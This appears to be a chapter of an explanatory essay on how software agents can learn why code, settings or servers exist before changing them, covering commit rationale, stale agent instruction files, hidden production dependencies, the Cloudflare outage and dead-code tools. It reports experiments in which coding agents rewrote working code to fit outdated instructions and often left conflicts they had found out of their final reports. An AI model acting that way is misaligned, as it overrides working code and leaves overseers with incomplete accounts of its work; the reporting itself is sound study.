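An agent that reads only the code and its comments will therefore miss most of the recorded needs. Issues are the best place to look, but they take longer to read because only about a fifth of the sentences expressed rationale, even in issues that contained some. The links can also mislead. Of the 339 records that Sun and colleagues initially collected, 48 were mainly about another change. Developers may have discussed some of the 29 missing needs in emails or chats, which the study did not cover.

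Parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have much better records. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) labelled 366 commits to the component that shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory, and found some rationale in 98.9% of them. They had picked this component because they expected good explanations, and they counted even words like "fix" and "cleanup" as rationale. In *CoMRAT* (2025), they ran an automatic classifier on five parts of the kernel and found rationale in 84.9% to 98.9% of commits, depending on the part. Linux encourages contributors to explain the motivation for each change, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the Java projects.

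How much an agent can infer from finding no recorded reason depends on how often the team records its reasons. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that a line of code is deliberate, and that accidental lines never have a recorded reason. If the team documents needs as often as the developers in Sun and colleagues' sample did, a deliberate line will have no recorded reason 46% of the time (29/63). A full search that finds nothing then lowers the probability that the line is deliberate to about 32%. If the agent reads only the commit messages, it will find no reason for a deliberate line 84% of the time (53/63), and the probability falls only to 46%. In a project that really explained 98.9% of its changes, it would fall to about 1%. An agent can estimate a repository's rate by checking a few dozen of its other changes.

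### When a language model supplies the reason

Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, had four language models describe the design decision behind each of 30 commits from its message and changed code. Developers had already described these decisions in an issue tracker, but the models were not given those descriptions. All four models scored above 0.81 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how similar their descriptions were to the developers'.

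But when one of the researchers read the answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, many described the change without giving a reason. In one case, the model listed the parts of the program that developers had modified but not the locking problem behind the change. Showing the model examples of good descriptions made its answers shorter, but the reasons were still missing. Karan and colleagues expect better models to have the same problem, because the commit usually doesn't contain the reason.

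A model that also reads the surrounding discussion can find more reasons, but it may attach the wrong one. Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus that searches pull requests, issues and comments as well as commit messages. In a test on 50 commits, it found 91% of the sentences that stated a need, but only 39% of the sentences it classified as stating a need did so. For 9 commits, it summarised a need where the researchers had found none. One of the commits only tidied the code and removed an unnecessary package, but Argus treated a remark about missing log messages as the need for it. This mistake is harder to notice than an invented reason, because the agent can quote a real sentence from the record.

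Using a stronger model did not help. Argus runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, and Sun and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with instructions adapted to each. Only 37% of the sentences GPT-5.2 classified as needs were actually needs, and only 22% of those Gemini 3 Flash did. The researchers suggest that stronger models may read too much into background remarks. The newest models may do better, but they would still have to work out which of several real problems led to a particular change.

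If there is no record of why a decision was made, a model can still come up with a good argument for it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, asked five models, all now old, for the reasoning behind 100 design decisions. The models gave 63% to 72% of the arguments that human experts had given. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's, but the researchers judged most of the others helpful and at most about 3% potentially misleading.

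This result is useful for choosing a design but much less useful for learning what a particular engineer was thinking, because a sound argument for a setting is not evidence that anyone had it in mind. If asked why a time limit is 37 seconds, a model might answer that this leaves a margin above a 30-second limit elsewhere, even if somebody typed 37 by mistake. If an agent saves this explanation as a comment, it will look like a recorded reason to the next agent, so the comment should be marked as a guess.

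People and tools also write false reasons into the record. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) describes a commit whose message gave improved monitoring as the purpose, although the change only removed a debugging line. A language model judged that the message matched the code with every prompting method tested. The message described the change correctly but was misleading about its purpose. To catch this, an agent has to check whether the change could have served the stated purpose.

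### Records that go out of date

A reason that was correct when someone wrote it down can be wrong a year later. This happens easily with the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of every session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since someone added them. In another study, a checking program found possible references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 public repositories.

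The experiment in which Codex CLI rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs tested what agents do with such files. The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might specify a print command for reporting messages, while the code used a logging system. The agents then had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between the two conventions. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of these choices and the code in only 4.2%.

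Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In one reply, it described the existing code as going against the instructions, as if the code rather than the file were wrong.

The paper attributes this to how the two sources reach the model. The agent software passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text on a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, the model gives an outdated description of the code more authority than the code itself.

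The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The share of runs that passed all the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%, because Codex CLI no longer rewrote anything.

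This doesn't show that agents should always trust the code, because the file was the outdated source in every project. If a team has just adopted a new rule and not yet updated its old code, the same sentence will lead an agent to copy the old practice. An agent can check the version history to see whether the team changed the rule or the code more recently. A rule from 2023 is probably obsolete if the team converted all its code to a different convention in 2025.

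*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, one named the former location of a piece of code, and one described a procedure that used an old folder. Two Claude models had to fix small bugs in these projects with the line left as it was, corrected or removed. The table shows the number of runs in which an agent used the outdated location.

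| Line in the instruction file | Outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The code-location line named a file that no task required, so it did no harm. The outdated test command mattered because an agent usually runs the tests after fixing a bug. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 7.8 steps per task instead of 5.8, though the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. They could not detect a difference in effort for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, whose runs varied more.

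The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had, so the results alone would not have shown a problem. But Sonnet's first check of the repair ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command. The command failed because the folder was missing, but the computer reported success because Sonnet had sent the output through a second command that shortens long text, and that command worked.

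Deleting an outdated line worked less well than correcting it. In the procedure case, agents without the line still guessed the old folder from the project's layout in a quarter of the runs. Sonnet needed as many steps without the test command as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In 732 runs, no agent corrected an instruction file. Nobody had asked them to, but the next agent will run into the same line.

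### A question with a misleading answer

If the records are missing or out of date, the agent can ask someone. The best-known case in software where asking failed involved only people, and the original bug report, emails and security advisory are public.

In April 2006, a user of Debian, a Linux-based operating system, reported warnings from Valgrind, a tool that detects when a program uses uninitialised memory, which the program has reserved but not yet filled. The warnings concerned the random number generator in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. The generator keeps a pool of unpredictable data from which programs make their secret keys.

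Two nearly identical lines of code were responsible, and each mixed the contents of a block of memory into the generator's calculations. One ran when a program requested random numbers. It mixed in whatever was already in the memory where the result would go, which added little randomness. According to a comment next to it, the line triggered warnings from Purify, another checking tool. Developers could leave the line out by changing a build option.

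The other line put fresh randomness into the pool when a program supplied it, for example from the operating system. It caused warnings only because some programs passed in blocks of memory that they had not completely filled. It had no comment explaining what it did.

On 1 May 2006, Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's OpenSSL package, wrote to an OpenSSL mailing list about both lines. Roeckx described the problem as uninitialised memory going into the pool and suggested disabling both, but added, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). Roeckx was also unsure how much randomness uninitialised memory provides. Ulf Möller, an OpenSSL developer, replied, "Not much. If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them."

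Möller's answer, "Not much", was correct about uninitialised memory, but Roeckx had treated the two lines as equivalent in his question, and Möller did the same in his reply. It was also unclear whether Möller favoured removing the lines from a test version, which is all that debugging requires, or from the version everyone would install. Roeckx disabled both lines in the Debian package, and the first affected version entered Debian's development branch in September 2006.

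After that, almost the only thing that varied between runs of the generator was the process ID, a number Linux gives each running program. By default there are at most 32,768 process IDs, so a program could produce only about 32,768 different keys of a given type and length on a given kind of processor. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one.

Debian published a security advisory on 13 May 2008, after Luciano Bello discovered the flaw. Users had to install the repaired library and replace every key they had made with the faulty one. They also had to give up some sound keys made on other computers. Each signature with a DSA key, a common type, requires a new secret random number, so signing on an affected system might have exposed the key.

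Roeckx found the lines, admitted not knowing their effect and asked people who should have known. A small change to silence a warning normally gets less care than this. But nobody in the exchange explained what the second line was for, and Chesterton would have required that explanation before anyone removed it. A narrower question might have exposed the mistake, such as which parts of the program use the line and whether any of them pass it data that matters. Encryption seemed to work normally without the line, so no failure alerted anyone for about 20 months.

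### What an answer is worth

An agent should treat an answer as evidence, and its strength depends on what the person would be likely to know. Suppose the agent puts the chance that anyone needs the unlabelled server at 32%. The finance manager, who would know of a use half the time if there were one, replies that there is none. The probability falls to

(0.32 × 0.5) / (0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68) ≈ 0.19.

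If the manager doesn't reply, the estimate should hardly change, since busy people ignore messages about servers they need as well as ones they don't. A second "no" from someone on the same team also adds little if both people rely on the same list of servers.

When someone says to keep something, their answer is most useful if it includes a detail the agent can check. If they say "It sends the year-end accounts to the auditors every January", the agent can look for that job on the server, and perhaps for a file the auditors received. "Keep it, I think it's important" gives the agent nothing to check, and might come from someone who has confused two machines.

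### Whether agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents ask for information that a task leaves out. The researchers removed details from real bug reports and let the agents question a simulated user who had the full version. Asking improved the agents' performance by up to 74% compared with working from the incomplete reports alone. But the models tended not to ask unless encouraged to, and they had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones.

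*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, on the most complex tasks in ordinary use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The comparison includes questions of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the agent asks about an unexplained setting before changing it.

Both studies are mainly about finding out what the user wants, but the user often doesn't know the reason for an existing state either. The manager who wants a lower cloud bill may never have heard of the server, so the agent has to work out whom to ask as well as what to ask. The version history or an access log may identify the author, but that person may have changed jobs, and the current owner of the year-end accounts could be a better person to ask.

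The experiments on outdated instructions also give some evidence on whether agents tell people about conflicts they find. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, agents used an outdated location in 133 runs but mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of the final reports. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually found that the test folder was missing while checking its repair, and it told the user in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vaguer, Sonnet found this out earlier, while reproducing the bug, and told the user in none of 20 runs.

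In the other experiment, Codex CLI mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in only 2 of 80 runs without the added sentence, while Claude Code mentioned it in 79. With the sentence, which asked for a list of inconsistencies, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

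## Hidden dependencies in production systems

A hidden dependency exists when something relies on part of a system and nobody has declared this anywhere an agent would normally look. For example, the engineer who set up a server may know why it exists but not who has started using it since. Hidden dependencies do the most damage in production systems, the live systems that users and businesses rely on.

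### How an accident becomes necessary

Suppose a program writes a sales report every night and usually finishes around 2:10. Someone on another team notices that the file is always there by 3:00 and schedules a job to import it then. A year later, a programmer adds a check to the report program, which now finishes at 3:30. The import job still runs without an error, but it loads the previous day's sales. As with the alphabetical customer list, nobody had promised the behaviour that the import job relied on, and neither program's code mentions the other.

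Engineers call the general pattern Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google. The law is that once a system has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its developers promised in the documentation. These behaviours include the order of results, the wording of error messages, response times and even bugs.

The law depends on how many users count as "enough". If each of n users has an independent probability p of relying on some behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is

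1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each user independently has a one in a thousand chance of relying on a particular behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1% for 10 users, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. An agent changing a public service should therefore assume that nearly every behaviour has someone relying on it, but that assumption would be excessive for a script that three people use. Real users aren't independent, because they copy each other's code. This makes it more likely that nobody relies on a behaviour, but also that many people do if anyone does.

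In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a version of the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. One team's model writes its predictions to a file or log that others can read, and a second team starts feeding those predictions into its own system without telling the first. Sculley and colleagues call the second system an undeclared consumer. When the first team improves its model, the second team's results may get worse, and the first team has no list of readers to warn. Access restrictions help because each new reader has to ask for permission, but a list of who has access doesn't show who actually uses it.

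Settings can also acquire extra uses. In *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2021) found that developers commonly reuse an existing setting in a second part of a program instead of creating a new one, and that this leads to inconsistencies. For example, a time limit created for backups might later control customer uploads too. Its name and the note beside it would still mention only backups, so an agent could correctly conclude that the recorded purpose had lapsed, change the limit, and break the uploads.

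### How settings depend on one another

Researchers have mostly studied these dependencies by collecting failures. In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) examined 546 configuration errors, 309 from a commercial storage system and 237 from four open-source systems. Most were mistakes in the value of a setting. Depending on the system, 12.2% to 29.7% of those mistakes came from values that were inconsistent with each other. Of all errors, 21.7% to 57.3% involved configuration outside the system, sometimes on a different computer. An agent that reads only the files of the program it is changing can easily miss this kind of problem.

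Many configuration errors also give no clear warning. In *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found 823 problems on online forums and support channels that people had solved by changing a setting. In 317 of them, the software had produced no clear error message. In another 165, a setting pointed to something that didn't exist, which also happens when an agent deletes a file that a setting still names. People are more likely to ask for help with a puzzling failure than an obvious one, so silent failures are probably less common among configuration errors in general.

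*Understanding and Discovering Software Configuration Dependencies in Cloud and Datacenter Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines how settings depend on each other in 16 widely used systems. Eight belong to the Hadoop family, which stores and processes large amounts of data across many computers, and eight belong to OpenStack, which companies use to run their own clouds. The researchers searched the systems' manuals and setting descriptions for settings that seemed to affect each other, then checked each candidate against the code. They found 521 dependencies, 97 of them between settings in different systems.

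| Type | How the settings are linked | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One setting determines whether another has any effect | A switch for detailed timing statistics, and the list of intervals to measure | 263 |
| Value relationship | One value limits another | The minimum number of worker threads can't exceed the maximum | 163 |
| Default value | An empty setting takes its value from another | The folder for one kind of file is also the default for another kind | 56 |
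| Behavioural | The program uses both values in one operation | A server's address and its port number | 23 |
| Overwrite | One program replaces a value set for another | A resource manager imposes its own retry rule on the storage system | 16 |

Control dependencies can make a useful setting look useless. If the statistics are switched off, an agent can change the list of intervals and see no difference. It may then delete the list as dead configuration, and nobody will notice until someone turns the statistics back on. With a default-value dependency, the agent may find the second setting empty, because that setting takes its value from the first when left unset.

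Chen and colleagues then built a tool called cDep, which looks for dependencies in the code, and ran it on the eight Hadoop systems. cDep found 448 dependencies that their search of the manuals had missed. When they checked the documentation again, 423 of these weren't in it. With the 313 they had already found in those systems, this makes 761 known dependencies, of which the documentation covered 338, or 44%. The true share is probably lower, since cDep doesn't find everything. Many of the undocumented ones are fairly mild, since 270 of the 448 were control or default-value dependencies, which generally don't crash a program.

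Serious hidden dependencies can go unnoticed for a long time. HBase, a database, stores its files in a separate system called HDFS. One time limit in HBase must be at least as long as the sum of three other times, two of which belong to HDFS. If it is shorter, HBase can get stuck in an endless loop while recovering from a failure. Neither program checks this, so an agent that lengthened one of the HDFS times could restart everything, run the usual tests and see no problem until a machine failed months later.

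A successful restart is weak evidence for most other settings too. Chen and colleagues found that the programs checked 66 of the 163 value relationships at startup, checked 68 only later, when they needed the relevant feature, and never checked the other 29. In 50 cases, the program replaced a bad value with one that worked, and in 39 of those it didn't notify the user. An agent could read the bad value in the configuration file and believe that the program was using it.

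Even a setting that is compatible with all the others may stop working as the system grows. *Who is in Charge here?* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced 705 settings through the code of ten large systems. About two-thirds of them interacted with a fixed number in the code or with something that varied while the program ran, such as the amount of data. One setting limits messages to 1 MB by default, which is normally enough. But a large HBase installation recovering from a power cut had hundreds of logs to read, exceeded the limit and crashed.

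The history of a setting can show whether someone has already run into such a problem. Zhang and colleagues read 1,178 commits from 2017 to 2019 that changed how four cloud systems handled configuration. When developers made a fixed number adjustable, more than half the time it was because the fixed number had caused serious trouble. In 31.3% of changes to a default value, they picked the new value to work around a reported problem, and they mentioned systematic testing in only 28.1%. So an odd default may well be a workaround, and it may be obsolete if someone has since fixed the original problem.

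Zhang and colleagues also found that developers had added most settings checks after a live system failed or had performance problems. A check is therefore a useful clue that something once went wrong. An agent can infer much less from a missing check, because the failure it would prevent may not have happened yet.

### Failures between systems that each work

Two programs can each do what their documentation specifies and still fail together. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, call these cross-system interaction failures. They read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services and attributed 11 of them, or 20%, to such failures. These 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services.

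In one of the Google incidents, Google had deregistered a monitor that measured how much capacity its User-ID system was using, but the monitor kept reporting a usage of 0. A separate program that allocates capacity treated the 0 as an expected load of zero and reduced the User-ID system's allocation. The User-ID system then failed, which affected YouTube and Gmail. It was reasonable for a monitor with nothing to measure to report 0, and for the other program to reduce the allocation when it read zero load. To predict the outage, an agent retiring the monitor would have needed to know that another program read its output and how that program would respond to a 0.

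Tang and colleagues also collected 120 such failures from seven open-source systems that companies often run together. In one, HDFS reported the size of a compressed file as −1 to mark it as compressed. Spark, a data-processing program, required every file size to be zero or more, so its jobs failed. A programmer who saw only the HDFS code might have thought the −1 was a mistake and replaced it with the real size. That would have helped Spark, but it could have broken any other program that used the −1 to recognise compressed files.

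The 20% comes from a small sample, and Tang and colleagues often had to use their own judgement because public reports give few details. *CloudIR-Bench* by Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) is a newer and larger collection, with 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The reports include configuration errors and failures of services that other services depend on, but Tran and colleagues don't count the incidents in each category, so the collection doesn't provide a better figure. They also caution that public reports may omit some causes because engineers choose what to include.

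#### Why these figures don't give the risk of a change

All of this research counts failures or potential failures, but an agent needs the probability that a change will break something, which is the number of harmful changes divided by the number of all changes. Incident reports don't provide that total because they leave out the hundreds of settings that engineers removed without trouble.

Configuration changes can contribute to a large share of incidents even when each change carries little risk. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from Facebook, where misconfiguration contributed to 16% of production incidents and engineers committed configuration changes thousands of times a day. If a company makes 3,000 changes a day and two changes a week cause incidents, the risk per change is 2 in 21,000, or about 0.01%, even if those two incidents are most of the company's weekly total.

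That low figure wouldn't apply to the unlabelled server from the cloud bill example either. Most configuration changes are routine and made by people who know the system, whereas the agent would be removing something nobody has explained. A company could measure the relevant risk by recording every such removal, including the harmless ones, and counting how many it had to reverse. The published studies are more useful for showing an agent where to look for hidden dependencies, such as in other programs' settings and in code that runs only during recovery.

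### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects many other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, a change to the permissions on one of its databases made many of those sites unreachable for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day, so we can ask what an agent making the same change could have known at each step.

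The database software, ClickHouse, spreads its data over many machines. Cloudflare's users normally query tables in a database called "default". These tables collect results from a second database, "r0", which holds the data on each machine. Users already had implicit access to r0, but when they asked ClickHouse for a list of tables or columns, it listed only those in default. Cloudflare wanted queries to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that it could set limits for each user and keep one bad query from affecting everyone. As part of this work, it made the access to r0 explicit at 11:05 UTC, and the lists then included those in r0 as well.

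An agent with this task would have found a sound reason for the change, because the old lists left out tables that people could use. It might well have considered this a defect. Asking why the lists were incomplete would not have helped much, because the danger came from what someone had since built that relied on them.

The agent could easily have seen the new behaviour by listing a table's columns on a test machine before and after the change. Each column would have appeared once before the change and more than once after it. The agent would then have needed to check whether any program used such lists. ClickHouse can log the queries it runs, and one relevant query ran every five minutes, so searching even an hour of logs would probably have revealed the dependency.

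That query belonged to Cloudflare's Bot Management system, which uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a person or a bot. The model relies on a list of features, or traits of a request. To build the list, the query retrieved the names of all the columns in a ClickHouse table, but didn't specify which database the table was in. This had always worked because only one database was visible. After the change, the query also returned the columns from r0, and the resulting file was full of duplicates.

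An agent that found the query would have had to trace the file to the software that loads it. Cloudflare sends the file to every machine in its network, where the software that handles web traffic reads it. To save time, that software reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit looked generous. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the software stopped with an error, and visitors got an error page.

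Even an agent that knew about the limit might have approved the change, because two copies of 60 features make 120, well below 200. Cloudflare reports that the number of rows "more than" doubled, but to get from about 60 to over 200 it must have more than tripled, and the report doesn't explain the difference. An agent would therefore probably have misjudged the change by reasoning alone, but it would have found the problem by running the file-building program on an updated test machine and loading the result.

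Failures began between 15 and 23 minutes after the change (the report gives both 11:20 and 11:28). An agent that checked the database right after making the change would have found it healthy. Cloudflare was also updating the database gradually, which normally limits a fault to a small part of a system at first. But a single updated machine could produce a bad file, which then went to the whole network. Five minutes later, the query might run on a machine without the update and produce a good file, so the network recovered and then failed again.

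This made the cause harder to find. Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped distributing the bad files at 14:24, restored an older file, and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. An agent that had recorded its change to the database and watched the whole network could have suggested that change as the cause much earlier, since the errors had started within half an hour of it. But large companies like Cloudflare make many changes, so an agent that reversed its own work whenever errors rose anywhere would often undo changes that hadn't caused them.

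The effects also differed between customers because Cloudflare was moving from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one. The older version didn't show error pages, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked real people. An agent that checked the older version only for error pages would have missed this problem.

Cloudflare has since said it will check the files its own systems generate as strictly as it checks input from users. This would protect the traffic software from other bad files, whatever produced them, and wouldn't require anyone to list every program that reads a column name.

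### What tools can find

One way for an agent to find dependencies before it changes anything is static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. cDep, a tool that uses this method, finds each place where the code reads a setting, marks the variable that receives the value, and follows the mark through calculations and calls to other parts of the program. It reports a dependency if two settings' marks meet, for example because the code compares their values. Only 6% of its reports were wrong. It analysed the eight Hadoop systems in less than three hours, whereas the original search through the manuals of all 16 systems took 20 person-months.

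cDep missed 38 of the 313 dependencies that Chen and colleagues already knew about in those systems. Fourteen had no pattern in the code that it could recognise. For instance, HDFS has one list of machines that may connect and another of machines that may not, and no machine should be on both, but the researchers found no code that compares the two lists. Another 13 involved programs that replaced settings in unusual ways, and the rest passed through outside libraries that cDep doesn't analyse. It also doesn't cover competition for resources, such as two programs that each work with the memory they have but not if one of them takes more.

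A tool like cDep would probably not have found the problem at Cloudflare. There, a permission affected the results of a database query, the results went into a file, and a different program read the file. The file passed on a list of names that had become too long, not the value of a setting.

*CfgNet* (Simon, Ruckel and Siegmund, 2023) compares configuration files to track settings that must have the same value across a project, even when the files belong to different tools and use different formats. For example, if a program listens on port 8080, the file that tells other programs where to find it must also contain 8080. An agent that changes one port number can then see that it has to change the other. Two settings may be equal by coincidence, so a match is only a reason to look more closely.

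When there are many similar machines, an agent can compare them to find unusual values. *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure* describes an early system that compared a faulty computer's settings with those of a sample from a database of 87 machines, then ranked the settings most likely to be wrong. This works for faults, but it could mislead an agent that is tidying up, because a value that appears on only one machine may be a mistake, or somebody may have chosen it because that machine has a special job. The method also helps little with a server that has no equivalent elsewhere in the company.

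Log messages sometimes contain rules that a program's manual leaves out. In *ConfInLog*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) deliberately entered wrong values for settings in four server programs. For 85 of the 149 settings that produced a related message, the message explained what a correct value would be. They then built a tool that finds such messages in the code and infers rules from them. Earlier static analysis couldn't infer about 60% of those rules. The tool can only find a rule if a programmer anticipated the mistake and wrote a message about it, so it misses dependencies that no programmer knew about.

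An agent can also observe a system while it runs. *Context-based Online Configuration-Error Detection* (Xie, Panigrahy and Kumar, 2011) describes a tool that learns which settings programs normally read in which circumstances and reports departures from that pattern. It doesn't need the source code, so it also works on software a company has bought. Network records can show which machines connect to a server. But, like AWS's idle checks, these methods miss anything that doesn't happen during the recording, such as the HBase recovery loop.

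Engineers can find disagreements between systems by running them together. Tang and colleagues wrote a test that passes data between two data systems, Spark and Hive, and compares the results. It exposed 15 new discrepancies, nine of which the developers have acknowledged. The systems' own tests had evidently missed them, even though both systems are mature and widely used. To use this method, someone first has to know which two systems to connect.

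A language model can read code, settings and logs together, which should help it find dependencies that span them. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. The closest result in *CloudIR-Bench* concerns failures that have already happened. Tran and colleagues gave models an incident's title and a summary of its symptoms and asked for the cause. In a manual check of 375 answers from three models, 99 were correct (26.4%), and only seven of those were precise. In one incident, a change to the system that distributes traffic had stopped customers from attaching files to support requests. One model's answer was an unspecified problem with the "backend service, API, or database". These models are now old and couldn't inspect the systems involved, so an agent with access to the logs should do better. But the symptoms alone often don't contain enough information to identify the cause,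 even for a stronger model.

The simplest way to look for what depends on the unlabelled server is to search the company's code and settings for the server's name and address. This would find the other team's script if the script contains either one. It would miss a script that assembles the address from several parts, a spreadsheet on an accountant's laptop that loads figures from the server, and an outside auditor who downloads a file once a year.

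The agent can weigh an empty search the same way as the finance manager's "no". If the search would find a real use 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that anyone needs the server from 32% to about 4%. The agent can estimate the search's success rate by running it on servers with known uses and measuring what share of those uses it finds.

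## Switching something off to see what breaks

An agent that has read the records, asked people and traced dependencies may still not know whether anything relies on the unlabelled server. It can learn more by making the server unavailable in a way it can undo, then watching for failures. This is a switch-off test, which engineers also call a scream test because someone will complain loudly if the server mattered.

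Before switching something off, engineers usually look for weaker evidence that nothing needs it, such as tests that still pass or records that show no use. They may then interrupt it briefly, switch it off for longer, and delete it after a waiting period. Each step generally provides stronger evidence but causes more harm if something turns out to need it.

### Tests that still pass

When an agent deletes code, the easiest check is to run the project's automated tests. A failure is good evidence that something needs the code, but a pass is much weaker evidence that nothing does, because tests cover only what someone thought to check.

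Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues emptied methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) in 21 Java projects and reran the tests (*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, 2018). They included only nontrivial methods that the tests already ran. For 2,540 of the 28,808 methods, or 9%, no test failed. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across the projects. In one project, some methods were supposed to write the same data to two places, and the test checked only that they matched. With the methods emptied, both places were empty, so they still matched.

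Many of these methods may not matter much. Developers from three projects looked at 101 of them and thought only 30 were worth testing better. But the 9% leaves out code that the tests never run. Apart from one huge project whose tests ran 1% of its methods, the tests ran about 53% of the methods in these projects, so an agent could have emptied any of the other 47% without a test failing.

Code that tests miss often handles failures. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) examined eight tools that strip unneeded code from programs. For each of 11 programs, they chose one feature to keep, such as creating a folder with certain permissions, and worked out by hand which code it needed. Tools that kept only the code used in test runs removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They often removed error handling and code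 that stops simultaneous tasks from interfering with each other. Static analysis tools instead kept far too much.

Passing tests are even less useful for the unlabelled server, because the company's tests probably run on other machines and never contact it.

### No recorded use

Google's Sensenmann system finds unused code partly by checking whether anyone runs it. Google has a graph of which programs use which libraries, so Sensenmann can propose deleting a library that no program uses (Norman, 2023). But an abandoned program would make all its libraries look necessary. Google therefore logs every run of its internal programs, and Sensenmann proposes deleting any program that has not run for a long time, along with the libraries that only it used.

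Google's testing system runs all tests automatically, including those for dead libraries. If Sensenmann counted test runs as use, it could only delete untested code, so it treats each library and its test as one item. An agent looking at the server has the same problem, since a nightly backup or a security scan will contact the machine whether or not anyone needs it.

Some programs run in places where Google can't collect logs, and some code exists only as an example for people to read. A lack of logged runs is not evidence that either is unneeded, so Google keeps a list of exceptions that Sensenmann skips. The list covers only what somebody has thought to add. For everything else, Google relies on engineers to review each proposed deletion. Sensenmann submits over 1,000 deletions a week and has deleted nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Norman doesn't report how many deletions were mistakes.

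Uber's *Introducing Piranha* (2020) describes a tool for a narrower job, removing expired feature flags. A feature flag is a switch in an app that Uber can set remotely, for example to give a new feature to a few users first. Once everybody has the feature, the app no longer needs the switch or the code for users without it, and Piranha deletes both. By then, Uber had used Piranha to remove about 2,000 flags.

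The app fetches its flags every time it starts, so records of use wouldn't show which ones are still needed. Uber instead looks for flags that are fully on or fully off and that nobody has changed for a set period, such as eight weeks. Piranha sends the proposed deletion to the flag's author, who can accept it, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still needed. This check is weaker if the author has moved to another team or left.

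#### How SCARF combines code and usage records

Meta uses a broader system, the Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF), to remove both code and stored data. SCARF starts with a dependency graph from static analysis of the code and adds records of what happens in production.

Suppose a website has a list that matches the address "/photos/" to the code that displays photos. Because the list mentions the code, SCARF would never delete it if it relied on the static graph alone. If the logs contain no requests for "/photos/", SCARF can remove the entry, then the code behind it, then anything that only this code used. The graph can also miss a real use, for example when a program stores the name of a piece of code as text and uses that text to call the code later. SCARF therefore searches for the name as plain text and keeps the code if it finds a match. This leaves some dead code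 in place, but Meta considers wrong deletions worse.

Earlier versions of SCARF checked each item separately and looked for code with no references to it, so they missed dead pieces of code that referred to each other. When Meta switched to analysing the whole graph, SCARF could delete such groups together, and it removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of Meta's largest codebases.

Engineers review most of SCARF's proposed code deletions, though in some programming languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to accept them automatically. Meta reports that SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code in five years, through over 370,000 proposed changes. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives 104 million lines in one year, which doesn't fit with the five-year figure. Meta also acknowledges, without giving a number, that some wrong deletions reached production because the analysis was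 wrong about how other code used the deleted part.

SCARF also guards against mistakes engineers can make when retiring a whole product. They might delete a data table that another product shares, or delete data before the code that writes it, so that the code writes more. With SCARF, engineers decide only about connections that cross the product's boundary, and SCARF works out the order of deletion for everything inside it.

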